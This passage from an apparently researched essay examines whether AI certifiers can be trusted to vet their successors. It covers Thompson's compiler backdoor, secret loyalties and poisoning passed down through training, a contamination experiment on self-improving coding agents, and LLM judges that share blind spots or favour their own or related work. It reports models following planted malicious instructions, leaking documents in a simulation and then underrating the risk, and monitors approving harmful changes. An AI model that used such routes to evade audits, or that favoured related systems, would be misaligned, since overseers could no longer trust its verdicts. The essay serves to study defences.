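so there is about a one in three chance that at least one goes wrong. To have a 95% chance of twenty good handovers, each would have to succeed with probability of about 0.9974, which allows one error in roughly 390.

It would also be hard to find out whether the true figure is 0.98. By the same rule as for clean test results, people would need about 150 handovers without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2%. They could instead rehearse handovers by asking the certifier to check successors with planted flaws, but real flaws might be harder to find.

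The consequences depend on whether the chain can recover from an error. Let pₙ be the probability that the nth certifier is sound, and q the probability that an unsound certifier is nevertheless followed by a sound one. Then

pₙ₊₁ = 0.98 pₙ + q(1 − pₙ).

Suppose the first certifier is sound, each sound certifier has a 2% chance of being succeeded by a flawed one, and each flawed certifier has a probability q of being succeeded by a sound one. If q is 0.5, the probability that the current certifier is sound settles at q/(q + 0.02), or about 96%. If q is zero, that probability falls to 67% after twenty handovers and 13% after a hundred, and eventually approaches zero. A hidden flaw that each certifier passes on to its successor would keep q close to zero.

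In a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, a reader suggests that a chain of certifiers could stay reliable forever if the chance of error shrank fast enough. For example, if it were 2% at the first handover and halved each time, the chances would add up to no more than 4%, so even an endless chain would have at least a 96% chance of never failing. But each certifier would have to be half as likely to err as the last while judging a more capable successor. The post's author also asks what reason anyone would have to trust the probabilities.

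A more practical remedy is for people to vet every new certifier without relying on the old one's verdict. If they were right 98% of the time, each certifier would be sound with probability 0.98, regardless of whether the previous one was sound. There would still be a one in three chance that at least one of the twenty was unsound, but its successor would probably be sound. The drawback is that people would have to repeat the whole examination at every handover.

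## What does the compiler trust problem teach?

Vetting each new certifier from scratch helps only if the old certifier has no hidden part in building or vetting its successor. Programmers have known about a similar problem since the 1970s, because they use compilers to build new compilers.

People write programs as *source code*, which other programmers can read. A computer runs an *executable*, a long series of numeric instructions that hardly anyone can read. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into an executable. The compiler is itself an executable, so somebody had to compile its source code, often with an earlier version of the same compiler. Security reviewers usually read source code, which is useful only if the executable matches the source code.

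### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used an award lecture to show how a compiler could break this link. The lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), builds the attack in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. It can't simply contain its whole text, because it would then also have to contain the text of that text, and so on. Thompson's program instead stores most of its text as a list of numbers, which it prints first as numbers and then as text. Another program can easily write a program of this kind, and the self-printing program can include any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

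The second stage shows that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source code. In the programming language C, "\n" stands for a new line. The C compiler is itself written in C, and its source code, roughly, defines "\n" as "\n". This works because the existing compiler translates "\n" into the right number. Suppose a programmer wants to add "\v" for a vertical tab. The existing compiler has no rule for "\v", so the programmer writes the number 11, the code for a vertical tab, and compiles and installs the new version. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v". The source code then no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the previous one.

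In the third stage, Thompson adds a malicious rule to the compiler. Whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it produces a version that accepts the user's password and also a password that Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this rule, so Thompson adds another. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules, using the self-copying method from the first stage. Thompson compiles this version, installs it, and deletes both rules from the source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source code with the installed compiler still gets a compromised compiler, which will produce a compromised login program.

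Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't protect people from code they have no reason to trust. The same attack could be hidden in other software that handles programs, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an early operating system. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces it to work published by Paul Karger and Roger Schell in 1974. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, says that someone did notice, because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Nobody in either account found the attack by reading the source code.

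### Tools made by the suspect

Compiling everything again from clean source code doesn't remove Thompson's rules, because the compromised compiler puts them back. Reading the executable might reveal them, but people need software to turn it into readable instructions, and Thompson had tampered with that software too. Compiler developers also have a standard test. They compile the compiler's source code with the compiler itself, compile it again with the result, and check that the two results match. Wheeler notes that this test catches many honest mistakes, but a compromised compiler that copies itself faithfully can pass.

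Inspecting a product with tools made by the suspect can't clear the suspect. If the tools would report "clean" whether or not the product was compromised, a clean report is no evidence either way. A report of a problem would still be worth investigating.

This applies to some of today's AI audits, such as METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own incident and Anthropic's use of Claude to examine new versions of Claude. Neither model is likely to contain anything like Thompson's rules, but if one had a hidden loyalty that affected its auditing, a clean report from a copy of it would be weak evidence of safety.

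### Checking with a second compiler

For many years, programmers widely believed that nobody could detect a successful attack of this kind. Henry Spencer sketched a way to detect one in a short online post in 1998. David Wheeler later worked out the method in detail, proved that it works under stated conditions, and named it *diverse double-compiling*.

The test needs the suspect compiler, A, its published source code, s, and an independent compiler, T. In the simplest case, A's developer built A by compiling s with an earlier copy of A.

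1. Compile s with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile s with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will look quite different from A, because T chooses different instructions for the same task. But if A faithfully implements s, X and A both implement s, so they should give the same output for the same input. When A compiles s, it produces A. When X compiles s, it should therefore produce A too, so Y and A should be identical.

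If A contains Thompson's rules, the comparison fails. The rules aren't in s, so an honest T doesn't put them into X, and X doesn't put them into Y. Y therefore lacks the rules and doesn't match A.

For the test to work, T must compile s correctly and must not contain the same hidden rules as A. Wheeler calls T "trusted", but means that people have good reason for confidence in it, which is closer to what Anderson calls trustworthy. The compiler that s describes must also always produce the same output from the same input. Some compilers don't, because they record the time in the output or let memory addresses influence it. T can be slow and limited, since it has to compile only one program.

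A match proves that the executable A corresponds to the source code s, so nothing is hidden in the executable. It doesn't prove that s is harmless, so somebody still has to read s. A mismatch shows that at least one condition failed, which may have an innocent explanation.

Wheeler tried the test on four compilers. It exposed a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately compromised. GCC, a large and widely used compiler, at first failed to match. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build process, contrary to its instructions, was reusing an old component instead of recompiling it. Once this was corrected, the two versions were identical.

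Using T to check A is safer than building everything with T, because an attacker then has to compromise both compilers, in ways that have exactly the same effect, instead of only T. The attacker also may not know which compiler people will choose as T, and people could even write one in secret. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness.

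An attacker could also add malicious rules to the source code of one version and delete them from the next. People who read only earlier and later versions would not see the rules, but the compromised version could have passed them on to later executables. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the test for every release or, if that is too much work, at unpredictable times.

### Reproducible builds and tiny seeds

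Comparing executables is useful only if honest people get identical results. A build is *reproducible* if compiling the same source code in the same environment always gives the same bytes (It's FOSS, *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*). Reproducibility used to be a goal for enthusiasts, but Debian, a major version of the Linux operating system, now requires it. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had started to block new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. The Reproducible Builds project counts 36,485 reproducible packages (95.4% of the total) in the next version of Debian for ordinary PCs, and 1,256 that fail.

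Anyone can rebuild such a package and compare it with the one Debian distributes, which would reveal tampering with Debian's build machines. The comparison would not reveal Thompson's attack if everyone used the same compromised compiler, because they would all get the same compromised package.

Another approach is to start from something small enough for people to read in full. Guix, another project that builds an operating system, used to start from ready-made executables. According to *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018), these came to about 250 MB and were nearly impossible to inspect. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the project traced more than 22,000 packages back to a program of 357 bytes.

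The program only reads pairs of characters such as "58" and writes the byte that each pair stands for, ignoring any comments. Its own source code is a list of such pairs, so Guix treats the 357 bytes as readable source code. This program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds another, until one can compile a simple form of C. That compiler builds a larger one, which builds old versions of GCC, which build newer ones. The eleven proof checkers that lead back to a simple Level 1 follow a similar plan.

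Even so, when Guix announced this result, a ready-made 25 MB program still ran the early steps, and people also had to trust the Linux kernel and the processor.

### How a certifier could pass on a loyalty

An AI model's weights resemble an executable, while its training data and training program together resemble source code. A certifier would resemble a compiler if it helped build the next certifier, for example by writing training code, labeling examples as safe or unsafe, or approving the finished model.

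*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) says a model has a *secret loyalty* when it advances a particular party's interests and the people who use or audit it haven't been told. The party might be a government or an executive at an AI company. The paper notes that a leading publicly released model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Such a bias in a certifier would be serious even if nobody had planted it.

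Suppose an insider trains a certifier to pass anything made by the company behind Marlow, the customer service agent. The certifier then labels 300,000 examples for training its successor, and marks a few of that company's unsafe systems as safe. The people in charge read the training program and find nothing wrong. They check some of the labels, and those are correct. The successor learns the same preference and later labels examples for the third certifier, possibly years after the insider has left.

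Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a more extreme version. Once AI does nearly all of a company's AI research, a secretly loyal model could tamper with the work so that every later model had the same loyalty. The note recommends making sure nobody can swap a deployed model for another, auditing each model after training, keeping tamper-proof records of all its training data, and taking extra care with data generated midway through training. Its author suspects that leading companies don't yet reliably prevent swaps.

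How urgent this is depends partly on how well audits work. The author thinks today's audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, and that the danger becomes catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. Narrow loyalties are harder to catch, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that checking a model's training data works better than questioning the model, which supports the case for keeping records.

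A model's secret loyalty could be more adaptable than Thompson's rules. The rules match a fixed pattern and make a fixed change, so they could fail if the login program changed enough. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model can choose what to do. A model with a broad loyalty could look for opportunities nobody had planned for.

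But inheritance could also be less reliable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* points out that a trained-in loyalty may generalise in ways its creator didn't intend, because nobody can predict the effects of training well. A certifier meant to favour one company might start to favour every online shop, which people would be more likely to notice. The preference might also fade after a few generations.

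Kwon and colleagues also want governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get evaluation tools from different sources than the systems those tools evaluate. A government with only one certifier could not do this when evaluating the certifier's successor, unless it kept another evaluation tool for that purpose.

### An experiment with coding agents

In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno tested an attack close to Thompson's on three experimental AI coding agents (*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*). These agents practise on a set of tasks and then rewrite their own tools or instructions to do better. The researchers contaminated the practice tasks and checked whether later versions of the agents wrote insecure code when given ordinary work.

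Two of the systems went on to write insecure code in the main tests. The third did so only after the researchers changed one of its internal instructions, and then with only one of the three AI models they tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the contamination in that system but not in the other two. Some of the researchers' attempts to introduce other security flaws failed.

Where the contamination worked, it was hard to remove. It survived further practice on clean tasks and on a general set of security tasks. The researchers then used their knowledge of the flaw to write new tasks, which removed it completely from one system. Another system stopped writing insecure code in the tests but kept a weaker form of the bad instruction, and the third still wrote insecure code in 8 of 30 attempts. Defenders who didn't know what the flaw was would presumably do worse.

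AI reviewers didn't reliably help either. One of the systems already had a committee of three AI judges, which let the harmful changes through. When the researchers added a security reviewer, it approved the first harmful change on the grounds that the agent needed the change to pass its tests. It rejected the next one, and the resulting agent wrote secure code. A certifier that reviews its successor could make the same mistake if it gives too much weight to the successor's test scores.

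Thompson's attack worked every time, while this one depended on the model and on how the agent improved itself. It was also much easier to see, because the models' weights never changed and the contamination was in instructions and code that a person could read. The experiment shows that AI systems can pass on a flaw after its source is gone, but it gives little evidence of how reliably a loyalty hidden in a certifier's weights would survive.

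### Why weights are not like executables

Diverse double-compiling has no direct equivalent for AI, partly because training seldom gives exactly the same weights twice. It uses random choices, which engineers can record and repeat, but it also spreads calculations over many chips that may finish in a different order each time. Computers round their results, so the order matters. In a common number format,

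(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1,

because the format has no room for the extra 1 in 10¹⁶ + 1. Over billions of steps, tiny differences like this can lead to different weights. Engineers can fix the order of the calculations, but this usually makes training slower.

If they did this for a certifier, an outsider could repeat the training and check that it gave the same weights, just as people check Debian's packages. A match would show that nobody had secretly added data or altered the model afterwards. Using independent software for the second run could also reveal tampering in the tools. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* reports that a compiler can insert a hidden behaviour into an AI model, and concludes that people need to know where everything came from, including the order of the training data.

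But a match would prove less for a certifier than for a compiler. After a match, reviewers can read the compiler's source code to find out what it does. They can't do the same with a certifier's training data, because there is far too much of it to read, and even someone who had read it all couldn't work out exactly how the certifier would behave. If the old certifier had mislabelled some of the examples, an exact repeat of the training would reproduce the loyalty.

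A second, independent certifier could label the examples, just as T takes the place of A, but a mismatch between the resulting successors wouldn't show that either certifier was dishonest. Two honest compilers can produce different executables that do exactly the same thing, because the rules of the language determine what each program should do. The analogy fails because no rules determine whether every borderline AI system is safe. Two honest certifiers would therefore label some examples differently, and the successors trained on those labels would differ too.

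A tiny seed has no obvious equivalent in AI either. People could train a new certifier from scratch without the old one's work, but the training data would still be far too large to read. If that data included recent internet text, AI systems, possibly including the old certifier, would have written some of it.

### What independent certifiers could still show

Comparing certifiers could still reveal a loyalty, but people would have to look for patterns instead of exact matches. They could start with the labels. If the old certifier had tampered with one label in every thousand, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered label (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An independent certifier could label the same 3,000 examples. If the two disagreed on about 10% of them, people would have a manageable 300 or so cases to examine. They could still mistake a tampered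 label for an honest error, or the second certifier might give the same wrong label, in which case there would be no disagreement to examine.

The total number of disagreements between two certifiers would be weak evidence of whether one was deliberately passing unsafe systems. Suppose both catch 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 candidates, 100 of them unsafe, they would disagree about roughly 970. If one certifier also passed five unsafe systems out of loyalty, that would add at most five disagreements.

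A better test would look for a particular loyalty. People could take 100 borderline systems and submit each one twice, changing only the name of the developer. If a certifier passed 60 of them under one name and 90 under the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. It might still have an innocent explanation, such as the second developer's better safety record. But if an independent certifier with the same information passed about 60 under both names, the first certifier's results would need another explanation. Kwon and colleagues similarly argue that loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that nobody intended, because loyalties benefit specific parties. However, nobody can test every possible party, and a certifier might recognise the test or be loyal only in circumstances that the test doesn't include.

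The second certifier also can't be as simple as Wheeler's second compiler, T. T can be slow and primitive because it has to compile only one program, whereas a second certifier has to understand the same candidates as the first. It would therefore be expensive and nearly as hard to vet. But a government could use Wheeler's idea of keeping the second certifier secret, so that an attacker wouldn't know which model to corrupt.

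The independence of the two certifiers matters most. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies, so one company's models can check another's. This seems right if a company's own executive planted the loyalty, but it is less convincing if a government infiltrated several companies and planted it. The argument would also fail if the second certifier had learned from the first one's verdicts.

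Wheeler considers a similar objection to using a second compiler. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Wheeler replies that his method has to handle only one input, the compiler's source code, and that it is meant to detect deliberate tampering, which is very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. Certifiers have to judge many different AI systems, so only his second point applies to them. If two independently trained certifiers agree, that is reasonable evidence that nobody has planted a loyalty in just one of them, but weaker evidence that their verdict is correct, because both could have made the same mistake.

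## Does the certifier share the blind spots of the systems it judges?

Two AI systems can make the same mistake without anyone having planted it. The certifier would probably be a language model, like most candidates, and would have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. Suppose a developer has the model behind Marlow write the shop's refund code and then check it for flaws. The model misses that a customer who paid part of the price with a voucher gets the full price back in cash. When the certifier checks the code, it will probably catch this flaw if it tends to miss different flaws from the model, but its approval adds little if it tends to miss the same ones.

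### When two checks miss the same flaw

Let a be the share of flaws that the first check misses and b the share that the second misses. The share that both miss is

P = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. It follows from the definition of correlation. Write 1 when a check misses a flaw and 0 when it catches it. The average of the two numbers multiplied together is P, and the amount by which P exceeds ab is their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)), gives r.

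If each check misses 10% of flaws and r is 0, 1% of flaws get past both checks. If r is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table gives P for other values when the two checks have the same miss rate.

| Miss rate of each check | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.5% |

A certifier's miss rate on flaws in general can therefore understate its miss rate on the flaws that reach it. Suppose a developer finds and fixes 900 of 1,000 flaws, leaving 100 for the certifier to catch. A certifier that misses 10% of all flaws would miss 10 of those 100 if its misses were uncorrelated with the developer's (r = 0), but 55 if r were 0.5.

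The correlation between two checks' misses, r, matters more as the checks improve. When their miss rates are small and equal, the chance that both miss a flaw is roughly r times the miss rate. Two checks that each miss 1% of flaws would both miss one flaw in 10,000 if they were independent, and about one in 200 if r were 0.5.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes, because accurate models agree most of the time by both being right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each were right only half the time, they would agree on 50%.

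Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree only that often, and a CAPA of 1 means they always agree. If the two 90% models agreed on 91% of the questions, compared with 82% by chance, their CAPA would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. With two possible answers and equal accuracy, CAPA equals the correlation between the models' errors. For multiple-choice questions, it also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice.

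Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

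An AI judge can overrate systems that share its mistakes even when it isn't favouring them, because without an answer key it compares each answer with what it would have said itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers when their own were wrong. A certifier that worked this way would tend to pass weaker candidates that shared its mistakes and raise false alarms about stronger ones that did not.

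Two studies found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models in all. They found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors, but more accurate models still shared more errors after the researchers controlled for company and design.

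Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a public leaderboard of 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports 87%.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, while r in the joint-miss formula measures how often they err on the same questions, so 0.6 should not be used as r. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, but only one of those questions is the same for both. That is the overlap expected by chance, so r is 0. If they choose the same wrong option on that question, they agree 100% of the time when both err. Now suppose they get the same 10 questions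 wrong but choose different wrong options every time. Then r is 1 and the agreement is 0%. Two certifiers that output only "pass" or "fail" can be wrong about an unsafe candidate only by passing it, so they would always agree when both erred, whatever r was.

### Measurements of r in 2026

Kohli (2026) has since measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.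 Reasoning step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent.

The correlation is higher among some newer and more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With a miss rate of 8%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% for independent judges. That is about 7.4 times the independent rate, and the researchers measured 7.7 times. On a second set of 300 pairs, from a dataset made for safety training, the three models were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60.

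Some of the correlation in errors might come from the questions rather than the models. Any two judges tend to fail on the hardest items, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among six leading models barely changed on the first set and fell only slightly on the second. An error in the answer key would also make two good judges look wrong together, but Gorbett and colleagues still found correlations of about 0.3 on simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors. Nobody has established why the best models fail together.

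*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some correlation is unavoidable when a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But a certifier also has to forecast how a candidate will behave with real customers, and behaviour that surprises one model may surprise them all.

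Every model seems to fail on a few of the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as Chen's statistical models predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. Chen also proves that for three or more models, these correlations can't determine how often all of them fail at once.

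None of these experiments measured how often two AI systems miss the same unsafe candidate. A model's errors about sentences or mathematics may be weak evidence of whether it would miss a hidden loyalty. If r for safety flaws were between 0.4 and 0.6, two checks that each missed 10% of flaws would both miss 4.6% to 6.4% of them. To measure r, people would have to run the certifier and the developer's own checks on the same systems with known flaws, and count the flaws that both missed. They could use models with planted behaviours, such as the 56 in AuditBench, although planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones.

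### Choosing a certifier that fails differently

Taking the certifier from a different company than the candidate may do little to prevent shared blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar approach with 15 models from five families, using probes of each model's internal activity to infer whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

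When the researchers used probes to read the models' internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% when they used the models' own answers. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated between the two models as the errors in the answers.

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than choosing a model from a different family. That is sound for the models they tested, which were wrong about false claims roughly a fifth of the time, so the joint misses expected by chance (ab) were about as common as those added by correlation. It may not hold for a certifier with a miss rate of 1%, because almost all joint misses would then come from correlation. It is hard to find an accurate model whose errors also have a low correlation (r) with those of the system it judges.

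Weaker models had a lower r in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The correlation between leading models and small, openly available ones was only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. On average, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the small ones 34%. The formula then gives a joint error rate of 5.3% for two leading models and 4.8% for a leading model and a small one. A judge that is wrong a third of the time therefore catches about as many of a leading model's errors as another leading model does, though it also raises far more false alarms. (Whether several certifiers should vote is a separate question.)

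A check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion would be better still. If the certifier runs Marlow's refund code on an order paid partly with a voucher, it will find that the refund is too large, even if every language model misreads the code. But the tests have to include such an order, and a certifier with the same blind spot as the developer's model might leave it out.

People can also catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both share an error. A certifying authority could ask the certifier, in separate sessions, whether a piece of code always respects the refund limit and whether it can ever exceed it. This gives only a minimum count of errors, because a certifier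 that confidently answers both questions wrong is still consistent. Gorbett and colleagues found that the method most often missed the errors of probes trained to be consistent.

### Preference for a model's own work

Shared mistakes would matter even if the certifier treated every system alike. But language models tend to rate their own work more highly, a bias known as *self-preference*. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good, and that training a model to recognise its own texts better made it prefer them more.

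Later work suggests that early tests overstated this bias. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and checked whether the judge still chose it. In one test, a small Llama model preferred its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time, but subtracting the rate at which it preferred other models' inferior answers left only 6.8 percentage points. Across the experiments they repeated, uncertainty explained about 90% of the self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

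Strict criteria don't always stop a model from favoring its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and the answers could be checked by running the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. The preference was much weaker when models judged whether a text followed simple instructions, such as using no commas, and only two of the twelve judges clearly showed it on that task.

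GPT-5's result may come more from shared mistakes than from self-preference. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging that code. Either way, a certifier would be most likely to miss flaws in a candidate built on the same model.

Self-preference persists in more recent tests. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Differences in quality did not explain the gap.

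### Preference for a model's students

A certifier may also favour candidates trained on text it wrote. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing one, and the student picks up some of that model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the advantage a student gets when the judge is related to the model that wrote its training data.

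The leakage score measures how much a judge favors a model trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between these students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this excess and the corresponding excess for Gemini.

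With one small model, the bias score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
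| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students, so asking a certifier whether it is biased towards a candidate probably wouldn't help. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, which suggests that the students had inherited a recognisable style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove that style, the bias score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test, using extra examples to adjust the judge's scores reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the judge's instructions did not help.

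Developers could exploit this bias. The company behind Marlow could train it on thousands of conversations written by the certifier, or by a related model, and Marlow might then get better marks without being any safer. The bias grew with the share of such text in the training data, and there was no clear level below which it disappeared. A certifying authority could require developers to declare which models wrote their training data. It could also rely more on questions with definite answers, since Li and colleagues found the least leakage in mathematics and more in writing and programming.

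### Judging an action in the same conversation

The same model can also judge the same work differently depending on where the work appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, mainly on computer code and on actions such as sending emails. A model might write a patch (a proposed change to a program) and then rate it in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the patch appears in the user's message.

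The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated patches that worked from patches that failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three working patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two failing ones get 7 and 3, the working patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

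When the model rated its patch in a fresh context, its AUROC for telling good patches from bad ones was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next reply and to 0.89 when it did so in the reply that produced the patch. Given one good patch and one bad one, a model with an AUROC of 0.99 ranks them in the wrong order 1% of the time, compared with 11% at 0.89. Ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones, so the model got worse mainly at catching bad patches, which is what a certifier most needs to do.

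Some other effects were larger. In one setting, where models had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code they were working on, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve the resulting insecure patch. When Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents in a simulation, it sometimes rated the risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but at 0 in the original conversation. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

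The effect came from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, not merely from telling the model "you wrote this". In a fresh context, ratings of the same insecure patches usually differed by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. Labels may matter more for questions of taste. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a task with no right answer, judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to choices labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. It would be safest not to tell a certifier who produced the work it is judging, unless it needs to know.

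A certifier that examines finished systems would normally do so in a fresh context, so the bias is a greater danger for checks at run time. It would be easy to have Marlow propose a refund and then ask it, in the same conversation, whether the refund is justified. But copying the proposal and the relevant records into a new conversation would probably give a more reliable answer, even from the same model.

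A fresh context restored the AUROC to 0.99, so a model that writes a bad patch may still be able to recognize what is wrong with it. But a fresh context can't remove mistakes the certifier would make in any conversation, a preference for a familiar style, or a deliberate decision to protect another model. Khullar and colleagues also caution that their tasks were simple and short.

People could easily overlook this bias when vetting a certifier. On patches written by a different model, the judge's AUROC was 0.99 even when the researchers presented the patches as its own earlier output. Vetting that used only ready-made examples would have missed the bias. If a certifier will check its own actions or help build its successor, people have to test it on work it has just produced, in the kind of conversation in which it will be used.

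## Could the certifier collude with the systems it judges?

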